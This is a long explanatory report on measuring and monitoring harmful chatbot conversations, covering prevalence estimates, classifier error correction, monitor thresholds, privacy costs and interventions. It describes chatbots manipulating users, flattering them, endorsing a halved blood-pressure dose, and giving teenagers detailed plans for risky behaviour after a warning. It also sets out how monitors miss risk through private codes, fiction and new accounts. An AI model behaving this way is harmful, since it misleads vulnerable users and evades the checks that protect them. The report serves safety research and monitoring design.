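In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress or heavy attachment in a given week.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

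The message figure for suicide covers more than the user figure, because it includes suicidal thoughts without a plan and implied signs. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the shares correspond to roughly 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups. Some people belong to more than one group. OpenAI describes the figures as initial estimates that may change substantially as its methods improve.

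OpenAI's 0.15% and Anthropic's 0.076% for severe reality distortion measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that ChatGPT is twice as dangerous. OpenAI counts people in a certain state, whatever ChatGPT wrote back, and its figure includes suicidal users who received excellent help. Anthropic's figure depends on what Claude wrote, so a suicidal user whom Claude answered well would not add to it.

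The figures also differ in whether they count users or conversations. Suppose 1,000 people each have ten conversations in a week, and one person mentions suicide in one of them. That is 0.1% of users but only 0.01% of conversations. If the same person mentions it in all ten, both figures are 0.1%. Anthropic's ratings for vulnerability and attachment describe the user's state but count conversations, and severe vulnerability includes people who are being abused or are completely isolated. The period matters too, because the same people may or may not show suicidal signs every week. A rate of 0.15% of users a week is also 0.15% a year if they are the same people, but could be as much as 7.8% a year if they are different people every week.

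Turning OpenAI's figures into a rate of harmful conduct requires knowing how often ChatGPT answers these messages badly. OpenAI announced how far the rate of bad replies fell, but not the rate itself. The compliance scores from its release tests can't be used instead, because the company chose those cases for their difficulty. As an illustration, if 0.05% of messages show suicidal signs and 1 in 20 of those (an invented figure) gets a bad reply, then 1 message in 40,000 both shows suicidal signs and gets a bad reply.

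### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

Both companies' estimates depend on classifiers that make mistakes, and when harm is rare, false alarms can outnumber the true cases. Suppose a company runs a classifier on a million conversations, of which 1,000 (0.1%) contain harmful advice. The classifier catches 800 of these (80% sensitivity) but also flags 1,998 of the 999,000 harmless conversations (a 0.2% false positive rate). In total it flags 2,798 conversations, or 0.28% of the million, which is nearly three times the true prevalence.

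The observed share is the sum of the true and false flags:

observed = sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Rearranging this gives the true prevalence:

prevalence = (observed − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

With the figures above, that is (0.2798% − 0.2%) / (80% − 0.2%) = 0.0798% / 79.8%, or 0.1%. The correction is exact here because we know the exact error rates in this example. A company has to estimate them, and a small mistake in the false positive rate changes the answer a lot.

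| False positive rate the company assumes | Prevalence it calculates |
|---|---|
| 0.10% | 0.225% |
| 0.15% | 0.163% |
| 0.20% (correct) | 0.100% |
| 0.25% | 0.037% |
| 0.30% | −0.025%, which is impossible |

Mistakes about sensitivity do much less damage. If the company assumed 70% or 90% instead of 80%, it would calculate 0.114% or 0.089%.

Staff would have to read many conversations to measure the false positive rate accurately enough. If they checked 10,000 harmless conversations, they would expect about 20 false flags but could easily get anywhere from 11 to 29 by chance. The calculated prevalence could then be anywhere from zero to 0.21%. To know the false positive rate to within 0.02 percentage points, they would have to check about 190,000 harmless conversations.

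Reading a random sample of the flagged conversations is far more efficient. In this example, about 28.6% of flagged conversations would be true cases, a share known as the classifier's precision. The classifier flags 0.28% of all conversations, and multiplying that by the precision shows that it correctly flags 0.08%. Dividing by the sensitivity of 80% gives 0.1% again. With a sample of 1,000 flagged conversations, the estimate would vary by chance only between about 0.09% and 0.11%. The company still needs a good estimate of sensitivity, which requires looking for missed cases among the unflagged conversations. Only about 1 in 5,000 of those is a true case, so reviewers should concentrate on the ones that scored just below the cutoff and adjust the totals for oversampling them.

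Sharma and colleagues give no false positive rate for their severe ratings, so nobody outside Anthropic can make this correction. If Opus wrongly rated just 1 ordinary conversation in 1,300 as severe for reality distortion, false positives could account for the entire published rate. If it made no such errors but missed more than about a quarter of the severe cases, the true rate would be above 1 in 1,000. The paper's narrow margins of error don't cover either possibility because they account only for chance in which conversations were sampled. OpenAI acknowledges the same difficulty and compares its task to screening for a rare disease, but it doesn't give error rates in its announcement either.

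Conversations that users have agreed to share are easier to check, but a company can't assume that the precision it measures on them also holds for ordinary traffic. People may be more likely to share conversations that went badly wrong or unusually well. If 1% of shared conversations contained harmful advice, compared with 0.1% of ordinary ones, the same classifier would have a precision of 80% on the shared conversations, and a company that applied that figure to its ordinary traffic would overestimate the prevalence there almost threefold.

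## Monitoring live conversations and setting the alarm threshold

A company can estimate that one conversation in a thousand goes wrong without knowing which one. A monitor has to find that conversation while there is still time for the chatbot to change its reply or for a member of staff to step in. The monitor's designers have to decide how much it reads, whose messages it judges and how suspicious something must look to trigger an alarm.

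### One message, one conversation, many conversations

The quickest check is to classify each message on its own. If the health coach tells the woman with the blood pressure tablets that half a dose should be fine, a classifier can catch that reply before she sees it. It would probably pass the coach's later suggestion of a ten-minute walk, because that message alone doesn't show that she felt light-headed. Catching the suggestion requires a monitor that covers the whole conversation. If she halves her tablets on Monday and asks about dizziness in a new chat on Thursday, the monitor also needs some record of Monday's chat.

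A monitor can detect pressure that builds slowly by keeping a running total, which takes less computation than rereading the entire conversation after every message. Suppose a classifier scores each reply from 0 to 10 for pressure on the user, and any single score of 7 or more raises an alarm. Replies that score 3 would never raise it, however many there were. But the monitor can also keep a total, cutting it by 10% at each turn and then adding the new score. If every reply scored 3, the total would reach 20.6 after eleven replies, so a second alarm set at 20 would catch the pattern. If only every fourth reply scored 3 and the rest scored 0, the total would stay below 9.

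Some evidence suggests that repetition is informative. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, describe a monitor built at Microsoft for eight kinds of chatbot behaviour, such as claiming to have emotions or asking the user to stay for the chatbot's own sake. They ran it on 705 of the conversations behind DelusionEval, all from users who had come to harm. After a reply that showed one of these behaviours, the next reply was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to show it again. They left out one behaviour, encouraging privacy violations, because it was too rare. They caution that nobody has yet shown which patterns predict harm to the user.

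A check across conversations can be as simple as counting flags. An alarm for a rise in weekly flags like the one alleged in the Raine case would need only the dates of the flags, not the text of the messages.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduces "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry earlier signs of danger from one chat to the next. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they would probably miss a case like the one Bowen Wan's parents describe, in which someone cuts down an epilepsy drug with no wish to die. OpenAI keeps the notes "only for a limited time", but the announcement doesn't give a number of days or mention any way for users to read or correct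 them.

The company built tests from difficult cases and reports how much more often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response in them. The gains within one conversation came from training the model to use earlier context, and the gains across conversations also involved the summaries.

| Where the warning signs appeared | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in one long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
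| In a separate, earlier conversation (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

OpenAI doesn't publish the rate of safe responses before or after the change. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%, and in the second case most of these users would still get a bad answer. The change seems to have helped, but unsafe responses may still be common.

OpenAI also scored the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality score matters more here because a mistake in a summary can affect later chats until the summary expires. If a summary recorded the woman's question about halving her tablets as a suicidal plan, ChatGPT might treat her next question about medicine as a crisis. In ordinary chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between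 replies written with and without the summaries.

### A quick screen and a careful verifier

A large model can judge a message carefully, but running one on every message is slow and expensive, so companies first filter messages with a smaller, faster one. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes using small, fast classifiers to pick out content about self-harm, which a reasoning model called Safety Reasoner then judges against a detailed policy. Even with this filtering, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of all computing power in some of OpenAI's launches.

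The screen needs high sensitivity, because the verifier never sees what the screen lets through. The verifier's main job is to remove false alarms. Akpinar and colleagues compared this design with a language model that judged every reply for all eight behaviours. On a sample from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with older OpenAI models, the screen cut the number of calls to the large model by 97.1%. (They also report that the two-stage version flagged 1.5% of those replies and the large model alone only 0.4%. The two-stage version is supposed to flag a reply only when the large model agrees, so at least one of those figures is probably wrong.)

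A verifier can be too slow to check a reply before the user sees it. OpenAI sometimes lets the conversation continue while Safety Reasoner works in the background, and steps in if it finds something unsafe. That is reasonable for emotional reliance that grows over weeks. But a user may follow advice about a dose within minutes, so a health-coaching chatbot should hold those replies until the verifier has finished.

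### Watching the chatbot as well as the user

Many monitors are built to find users in danger. Anthropic runs a classifier on active Claude.ai conversations. When it detects possible suicidal thoughts, or stories about suicide and self-harm, a banner shows the user sources of help. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar monitor for Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where four of the six researchers work. The monitor reads only the user's messages. A screen optimised for high sensitivity flags possible risks, a language model checks the flagged messages, and a confirmed risk triggers a banner.

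A monitor like this has nothing to detect when a user writes "I think I'll log off now", because the user is in no visible danger. But De Freitas's team found that companion apps often answer such a goodbye with emotional manipulation, in which case the fault is entirely in the reply.

Users won't reliably report manipulation themselves. In an experiment in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a presentation. The chatbot had instructions to use ten dark patterns, including flattery and invented memories. Participants could flag any message that looked suspicious, but 80% flagged none of the ten, although some had read a briefing on what to look for.

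A monitor that reads only the chatbot's replies has the opposite weakness, because it misses any danger sign that the chatbot ignored. Akpinar and colleagues' eight behaviours also leave out medical advice, so their monitor isn't designed to catch "half a dose should be fine". A deployer needs one monitor for the user's risk, another for the chatbot's conduct, and a check that compares their results to determine whether the reply took account of the danger. The deployer should keep the two scores separate, because a rise in user risk may mean that more people in trouble are using the app, whereas a rise in bad conduct on the day of a model update suggests a problem with the model.

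Monitors for user risk have trouble distinguishing users in distress from users in danger. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a test of a screening system on 250 posts from online forums. The system missed 10% of posts from a forum about suicide and flagged about 23% of posts labelled safe, many of them from forums about depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder. The labels were based on the forum rather than on what each post said, so some of the flagged posts labelled safe may have shown real risk.

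### How accurate the detectors of manipulation are

Three research systems look for manipulation or similar conduct in a chatbot's replies.

*Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIELD, a set of instructions that turns an ordinary language model into a supervisor. The supervisor checks for over-attachment, boundary violations, abusive role play, manipulative attempts to prolong a chat, and encouragement to withdraw from other people. It then either does nothing or adds a warning. The researchers sent 100 invented prompts to five models, and one researcher, a psychotherapist, judged 64 of the 498 usable replies to be inappropriate. SHIELD caught 38 of those 64 and also flagged 22 harmless replies.

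The paper reports that SHIELD cut inappropriate content by 50% to 79%, depending on the model, but this range was calculated by counting every caught reply as removed. Shorter instructions produced fewer false alarms but reduced the share of bad replies that SHIELD caught from 59% to 30%. Llama Guard 4, a ready-made safety classifier, caught none of the 64 bad replies when used as the supervisor, so a general safety filter may not cover emotional pressure.

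Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, which runs separately from the chatbot and checks each reply for five dark patterns. Its classifier agreed with the script on 92% of turns when the researchers chose it from nine candidates, but on only about 80% in the experiment. Most of the disagreements counted as false alarms, but some of those alarms may have been correct, since the chatbot improvised its wording and didn't always follow the script.

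| Detector | Test data | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIELD | 498 replies to invented single prompts, 12.9% inappropriate | 59% | 63% |
| Microsoft's two-stage monitor | About 190 replies, mostly to invented users, chosen to include enough bad ones | 76% | 86% |
| AI Watchdog | 4,200 live replies, 36% scripted as dark patterns | 87% | 66% |

The precision figures would be much lower in ordinary traffic, where bad replies are rarer. SHIELD flags about 5.1% of harmless replies. If only 1 reply in 1,000 were inappropriate, about 1 flag in 86 would be correct, instead of nearly two in three. *CompanionSafe* (2026), which presents another detector for companion apps, uses a test set in which 528 of 857 examples are unsafe. A company can use such a test to compare detectors, but it can't use the resulting precision figures to plan staffing.

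### Setting the threshold

Suppose a company handles a million conversations a month, of which 1,000 are serious. The screen catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That gives 900 + 9,990 = 10,890 flagged conversations, of which 8% are serious. The verifier reads all of them, keeps 90% of the serious ones and wrongly keeps 5% of the others. About 1,310 remain (810 + 500), and 62% of them are serious.

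Staff need about 218 hours to read the conversations that the verifier flags, at ten minutes each. Without the verifier, they would need 1,815 hours. The monitor has missed 190 serious conversations, 100 at the screen and 90 at the verifier.

The company can change these results by moving either cutoff. The error rates for the other settings below are also invented.

| Setting | Screen: sensitivity, false positives | Verifier: sensitivity, false positives | Flags for staff | Share that are real | Serious cases missed | Hours |
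|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict verifier | 90%, 1% | 75%, 1% | 775 | 87% | 325 | 129 |
| Starting point | 90%, 1% | 90%, 5% | 1,310 | 62% | 190 | 218 |
| Loose verifier | 90%, 1% | 97%, 15% | 2,372 | 37% | 127 | 395 |
| Loose screen | 97%, 4% | 90%, 5% | 2,871 | 30% | 127 | 479 |

Each loosening of the verifier finds more serious cases but takes more staff time per extra case. Moving from the strict verifier to the starting point finds 135 more serious cases for 89 extra hours, or about 40 minutes per case. Loosening the verifier again finds another 63 for 177 hours, or nearly three hours per case. That may still be a good use of staff time if the missed cases include people who could die. The loose screen finds no more cases than the loose verifier, and it sends the verifier almost four times as many conversations.

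These calculations depend heavily on the verifier's false positive rate, which is easy to measure wrongly. The 5% figure applies to harmless conversations that the screen has already flagged because they look dangerous. A company that measures the rate on ordinary conversations will probably get a figure that is too low. If the true rate on flagged conversations were 20%, staff would receive about 2,800 flags, and only 29% would be real.

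The same settings would give different results on another product. On an app for people in crisis, 10,000 of the million conversations might be serious. In that case, 94% of the flags would be correct, but there would be about 8,600 flags to read, and the monitor would miss 1,900 serious conversations.

Ash's makers faced this choice when looking for cases that the monitor had missed. Stamatis and colleagues ran a language model as a judge four times on each of 10,000 conversations from September 2025. If any run indicated suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the monitor hadn't flagged the conversation, clinicians read it. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep reading, so for another 10,000 conversations from December, the researchers required at least three of the four runs to agree.

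| | September: one run in four | December: three runs in four |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed by clinicians | 45 (16%) | 35 (51%) |

The data gave some support for raising the threshold here, though staff capacity alone is a weak reason to do so. In three of the September conversations, the user disclosed self-harm and received no crisis resources from either the monitor or the chatbot. The judge flagged all three in at least three runs, so the stricter rule would also have caught them.

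The same audit shows how much a monitor can miss without anyone noticing. Over the two months, the judge and Ash's monitor flagged the same 456 conversations, and clinicians confirmed another 80 that the judge had flagged but the monitor had missed. Even if all 456 were real, the monitor would have caught only about 85% of the cases the judge found. The chatbot itself gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80. All the users had agreed to share their data, and they may differ from those who had not.

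A monitoring system can use different thresholds for different responses. It can automatically show a helpline number at a low score, since this does little harm if the person doesn't need it, and send the conversation to staff at a higher score.

### How monitors fail, and how the failures show

A monitor can identify the subject of a conversation correctly but misjudge how serious it is. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when ChatGPT showed content it should have blocked, the usual reason was that a classifier had underestimated the severity. Staff can find these errors by grading conversations that scored just below the cutoff and comparing their grades with the classifier's.

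Slow drift in a conversation can make an alarm late even when it is correct. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a simulated suicidal conversation in which a companion app's content filter intervened only at turn 18, although the user had been discussing a plan throughout. The conversation resumed at turn 19. A count of flagged conversations would record this one as a success because it ignores the delay. A company can measure the delay by having someone mark the first turn that would have worried a careful reader, then counting the turns until the alarm.

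Fiction causes both false alarms and missed cases. Akpinar and colleagues also tested their detectors on *AICompanionBench* (2026), a set of real companion-app conversations with safety labels. The language model judge flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming a physical body. Many of these flags may be wrong, because most of the flagged replies contained stage directions between asterisks, such as a character taking the user's hand. But a monitor that ignores role play will miss a user who describes a real plan to a character. Anthropic's classifier flags both fictional scenarios about suicide and real disclosures, which seems sensible when the only result is a banner. If a few popular characters produce a high share of the false alarms, the monitor is probably misreading fiction.

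Slang and private codes can hide a risk completely from a monitor. One Ash user had explained to the chatbot a code of shapes and colours that stood for self-harm and how close the urge was. When the user later wrote only in the code, the monitor detected no risk, but the chatbot remembered what the symbols meant and offered crisis resources. Deployers can search for such cases by listing every conversation in which the chatbot gave a crisis number and the monitor raised no alert.

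A monitor tested in English may appear to work in other languages because it raises few alarms. SHIELD and AI Watchdog were tested in English, and Akpinar and colleagues sampled only English conversations from WildChat. If Spanish speakers trigger a third as many alarms as English speakers, they may be at lower risk, but the monitor may also miss more cases in Spanish. Running the same set of known cases in both languages would help to distinguish these explanations, provided that native speakers write the Spanish versions and include the expressions people actually use.

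A check across conversations doesn't work on new accounts because they have no history. It also fails when someone opens a second account or uses the app without logging in. One sign of this problem is a cluster of severe alarms in accounts only a few days old, with no milder flags before them. The monitor should treat an empty history as missing information, not as evidence of low risk, and rely more on the current conversation.

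### What scanning costs in privacy

The monitor scans every user's conversations, although the great majority of users are in no danger. In the worked example, staff would also read about 500 harmless conversations a month. These would tend to be among the most personal, because the classifier is most likely to wrongly flag expressions of grief and fear. Users who know this may stop confiding in the chatbot or switch to one without a monitor.

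Akpinar and colleagues suggest scoring only the chatbot's replies, testing detectors on invented or public data instead of routinely reading customers' chats, encrypting the results, and deleting them when they are no longer needed. They also warn against using a flag to judge an individual user. This is good practice for monitoring the chatbot's conduct, but a monitor can't detect that the chatbot ignored danger signs unless it reads the user's messages. Public data is also an uncertain guide to how accurate a detector will be on a deployer's own conversations. When the researchers checked their two-stage monitor's flags by hand, 97% were right on one outside dataset and an estimated 76% on another. A deployer would still need to check some of its own users' conversations, with their agreement.

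Checks across conversations also require the company to store some record of earlier ones. OpenAI's *Temporary chat FAQ* says that the company may keep a copy of temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety purposes, even though they aren't saved to the user's history. A count of flags or a short summary reveals less than a full transcript, but a note that someone was suicidal in March is still very sensitive.

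Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention from business customers who use its most capable models. In August, OpenAI announced a different approach called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that look for patterns across a customer's stored conversations and send OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. The customer keeps the text on its own servers, or holds the encryption keys if OpenAI stores it. The Next Web pointed out at the time that, until OpenAI published the technical details, outsiders couldn't check its claim that no employee reads the text.

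Both policies are mainly about misuse such as cyber attacks, and Private Safety Processing doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT accounts. A deployer that builds a health coach on another company's model shouldn't assume that the model's developer is watching for a user who deteriorates over several weeks, and would have to build that check itself.

End-to-end encryption makes monitoring harder still. In a messaging app, it lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read a message. When the recipient is a chatbot on a company's server, the server has to decrypt the message to answer it, so the company's software can read it. The monitor could instead run on the user's phone. AI Watchdog uses an openly available model partly so that it can run on a phone later, but in the experiment it ran on the researchers' server.

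Another option is confidential computing, in which the model and monitor run inside a sealed part of the server's hardware that the company's staff can't inspect. Remote attestation lets the user's device verify which program is running there. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that such methods can support both strong guardrails and privacy. These methods work best for automatic responses, such as showing a helpline number. If staff can't open a flagged conversation, they can't tell a true alarm from a false one unless the user shares it, and someone in crisis may be unable or unwilling to do that.

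## Choosing what the chatbot does when a risk is detected

A monitor's flag helps only if it changes the conversation. Suppose the woman with the blood pressure tablets tells the health coach that she has felt light-headed since her doctor raised her dose, that she thinks the tablets are poisoning her, and that she will take half until the weekend. The coach drafts a reply saying that she knows her own body and half a dose should be fine, and the verifier flags the draft before she sees it. The deployer then has several options, most of which it can combine.

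| Response | How it works | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse only the dangerous part | The model answers the safe part of the request | Some harmless detail goes too | The reply gives a warning, then answers in full |
| Question a false belief | The model acknowledges the fear but disputes the claim | The user may feel attacked | The model gives way when the user insists |
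| Give contacts | The reply or a banner shows where to find help | Many people see it needlessly | The number keeps appearing while bad replies continue |
| Switch models | A more careful model writes the next replies | The tone changes suddenly | The new model carries on like the old one |
| Suggest a break | The app interrupts a long session | It also interrupts harmless sessions | Most users dismiss it and stay |
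| Limit memory or persona | The software drops saved notes or a character | The user loses useful facts or a loved character | The old pattern returns within a few turns |
| End the chat | The user can't continue that conversation | Someone in distress may be left alone | The user opens a new chat at once |
| Restrict features by age | Minors get a narrower product | Some adults get it too | Minors keep using adult accounts |

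### One reply rewritten three ways

If the coach refuses only the dangerous part, it might write: "I can't help you lower the dose. Please ring your surgery or a pharmacist today, before you change anything, and tell them about the light-headedness. Leave the walk for now, and stand up slowly."

If the chatbot questions the belief, it might write: "That sounds frightening. Light-headedness after a dose increase is a known side effect and doesn't mean the tablets are poisoning you. The dose may be too strong for you, though, and your doctor can check. What made you think of poison?"

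If the chatbot only tells the user whom to contact, it might write, "For questions about medicines, speak to a doctor or pharmacist. If you faint or have chest pain, call the emergency number."

The partial refusal is the most useful for the next few hours, because it tells her what to do about the tablets and the walk. But it doesn't address her fear, so she may halve the dose anyway. The reply about poisoning addresses her reason for cutting down and might reveal a more serious problem, but it never mentions tonight's tablet. The list of contacts probably protects the company more than it helps her, since it would suit almost any user and doesn't say that halving the dose is a bad idea. A good reply would combine the partial refusal with the answer about poisoning, then add the emergency advice.

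A deployer can prompt such a reply without retraining the model. Anthropic describes adding instructions to Claude's system prompt in the middle of a conversation, for example when a classifier detects someone trying to produce spam. For the coach, the deployer could add that the user has reported light-headedness and that the reply must not approve a change of dose.

### Partial refusals and false beliefs

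OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give what it calls "safe completions", which may be partial or general when full detail could be unsafe. In August 2025, OpenAI said GPT-5 gave poor replies in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. The two models differ in many ways, so the figure doesn't show how much safe completions contributed.

A partial refusal can look responsible and still give harmful advice. Republic World's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT for Teens, Promising a More Age-Appropriate Chatbot* describes 2025 tests in which researchers from a watchdog group posed as vulnerable teenagers. ChatGPT typically warned them against risky behaviour, then gave them detailed, personalised plans for it. A reviewer who checked only for a warning would have passed those replies.

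A chatbot that questions a user's belief needs to do more than contradict it. In OpenAI's example of a good answer to the man who thinks aircraft are stealing his thoughts, ChatGPT also takes him through a calming exercise, suggests a doctor or a trusted friend, and asks what frightens him most. OpenAI planned a similar approach for someone who feels invincible after two sleepless nights and believes he can drive around the clock. It admitted that ChatGPT might treat such a claim as playful and reinforce it by responding with curiosity.

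### Suicide risk in Claude

Anthropic combines trained replies with a crisis banner. The banner's contacts come from ThroughLine, which maintains a checked list of helplines in more than 170 countries. Anthropic also tested whether newer models could recover when a conversation had already gone wrong. It gave them real conversations with older models, which users had shared, and had them write the next reply. Recovering is difficult because the model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them.

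| Anthropic's test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message with clear suicide or self-harm risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Whole conversation about suicide or self-harm | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Taking over an older model's conversation about mental health or self-harm | 36% | 73% | 91% |
| Taking over an older conversation, scored for correcting sycophancy | – | 16.5% | 10% |

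Anthropic measured these shares of appropriate responses itself, on models it has since replaced. Tests on single messages show almost none of the difference between the models. The low scores in the last row may partly reflect conversations that needed little correction, because Anthropic hadn't selected ones in which the older model had behaved badly. The smaller Haiku 4.5 scored 37% on that test because Anthropic had trained it to push back more. The company found that this could feel excessive to users and reduced it in Opus 4.5, accepting a lower score in return for a friendlier model.

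The evidence for the banner is indirect. Anthropic tells users that studies consistently find crisis counselling reduces distress, but those studies concern people who spoke to a counsellor, and many people who see a banner will not. A chatbot that shows a banner also still needs to reply well. Common Sense Media, a US organisation that assesses technology for families, credits Claude with providing crisis resources in emergencies, but advises teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support because the chatbot often misjudges whether to give information, listen or refer them to help.

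### Changing the model, the session or the character

OpenAI also sends sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Anthropic has tested having a newer model take over a conversation, and the results are a fair guide to what this can achieve. They suggest that the newer model can often steer a conversation about suicide back to safety. Flattery that is ingrained in the conversation may be harder to undo. If so, the deployer could give the new model a short factual summary instead of the old replies. Routing still depends on a classifier detecting the danger. Some ChatGPT users complained in September 2025 when they found that a different model was answering their emotional messages, so it is better to tell people about the switch.

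Break reminders are easy to add, and OpenAI shows them during very long sessions, but their benefit is uncertain. A company could randomly vary when they appear and measure how many people stop and how long they stay away, since the number of reminders shown would not measure either.

Limiting a chatbot's memory can remove a note that encourages flattery, but it can also remove the fact that a user was suicidal yesterday. OpenAI's safety summaries keep that kind of context for this reason. Limiting a persona is more precise. For example, a companion app can keep a character's name and humour while stopping the character from claiming to suffer when the user leaves.

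Some Claude models can end a conversation themselves. ETCentric's *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude’s Well-Being* reports that Anthropic developed the feature as part of its work on the possible welfare of its models, and regards it as an extreme measure for rare cases. Anthropic has told Claude not to use it when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. This limit makes sense for any chatbot, because ending the chat removes the chance to direct the person to help.

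### Restricting features by age

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). After a period with a two-hour daily limit, the company began phasing the chats out on 24 November, starting in the US. According to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*, it offered under-18s visual stories in which the user chooses how the plot develops.

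Many young users were upset. WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* quotes one who cried for days and another who used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist weren't available. KnowTechie found both anger and relief on the app's Reddit forum, where one user was angry but glad that their addiction might end. These comments don't show whether most young users ended up better or worse off. Some may have moved to other apps or lied about their age. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned that users could easily enter a false date of birth, though that guidance may predate newer checks.

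OpenAI chose to adapt its product for teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on 18 August, says that the company automatically moves users into the teen version if they give their age as 13 to 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18. The chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. There are break reminders, stronger limits on content about self-harm and eating disorders, and hours when parents with linked accounts can block access. (Parents can also receive alerts in some high-risk situations.)

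The announcement gives no results for the teenagers who use it. GPT-5.6 Sol's weaker score on eating disorders in that month's under-18 tests shows that the model's behaviour can still differ from the stated rules. Age estimates can also mistake adults for minors and minors for adults. If 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and the system catches 90 of them but misjudges 5% of adults, 90 minors and 45 adults would get the teen version, while ten minors would stay on the adult version. Adults need a quick way to correct the mistake, preferably without sharing more personal data than necessary.

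### The removal of GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying users within days, after protests. In late January 2026 it announced that it would withdraw the model on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Users petitioned OpenAI to keep the model, and some described losing it as losing a friend or partner.

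There was a good safety case for the removal. In addition to the improvements in mental health and emotional reliance, OpenAI reported that clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October 2025 version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Newer OpenAI models also did better in the DelusionEval replays. But these comparisons measure the quality of replies, not what happened to people who had grown attached to the old model. About two weeks' notice is short for someone who regards a chatbot as a partner. A deployer withdrawing such a product could give more notice, let people save their conversations, and watch for distress during the change.

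### Warning users about manipulative replies

A deployer or an independent tool can also leave the reply unchanged and tell the user what is wrong with it. In August 2026, Poonsiriwong and colleagues published a controlled test of AI Watchdog, which shows an animated dog beside the chat. When a classifier detects a dark pattern, the dog barks, names the suspected tactic and asks a question to make the user reconsider.

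The researchers randomly assigned 150 participants to five groups of 30. Participants made ten decisions in which the chatbot used a dark pattern to push one option. In one, it praised a hotel with lower ratings and a higher price than the alternative.

| Help given | Manipulative messages flagged | Decisions that followed the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
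| Briefing and a writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning that users could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written answer | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning clearly reduced how often people followed the chatbot. Half of the people who got no help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who got this warning. The groups were small, so the briefings may have helped too, and the difference between the two kinds of warning could be due to chance. These results give no good evidence that forcing people to write an answer does harm or that it is worth the interruption.

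The 18-point fall may overstate the protection. No group received the same suggestions without the manipulation, and many of the suggestions were harmless, so people could reasonably have accepted them. The dog also barked at about 13 of the 28 replies each person saw, and roughly a third of those barks came where the script called for no dark pattern, so some participants may have become suspicious of everything. Participants also did not have to pay for the hotel.

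*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, from October 2026, tested a more detailed warning in a study of 488 people. They sought advice from a chatbot that secretly tried to move them towards a harmful view, for example by encouraging risky decisions about money. After the chatbot's third reply, 238 of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. These participants could open a reply to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic and the hidden motive, or open a summary of the whole conversation.

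On a scale from 0 to 100, people without warnings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's view, and people with warnings moved 3.3, which is 12 points or 78% less. The margin of error for the 12-point difference runs from about 8 to 16. People with warnings also rated the advice as more biased and trusted the chatbot's intentions less, with an average of 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0 for people without warnings.

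A deployer shouldn't expect the same reduction from a real detector. The chatbot planned its tactic before each reply, and the interface read that plan instead of having to detect the tactic. When the researchers tried a classifier that saw only the text, its agreement with human readers was close to chance (a kappa of 0.11 at best). A chatbot that has learned flattery in training might not state a readable plan. The experiment also didn't test false warnings on an honest chatbot, so it can't show how much good advice people would reject because of them.

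### Why noticing and resisting came apart

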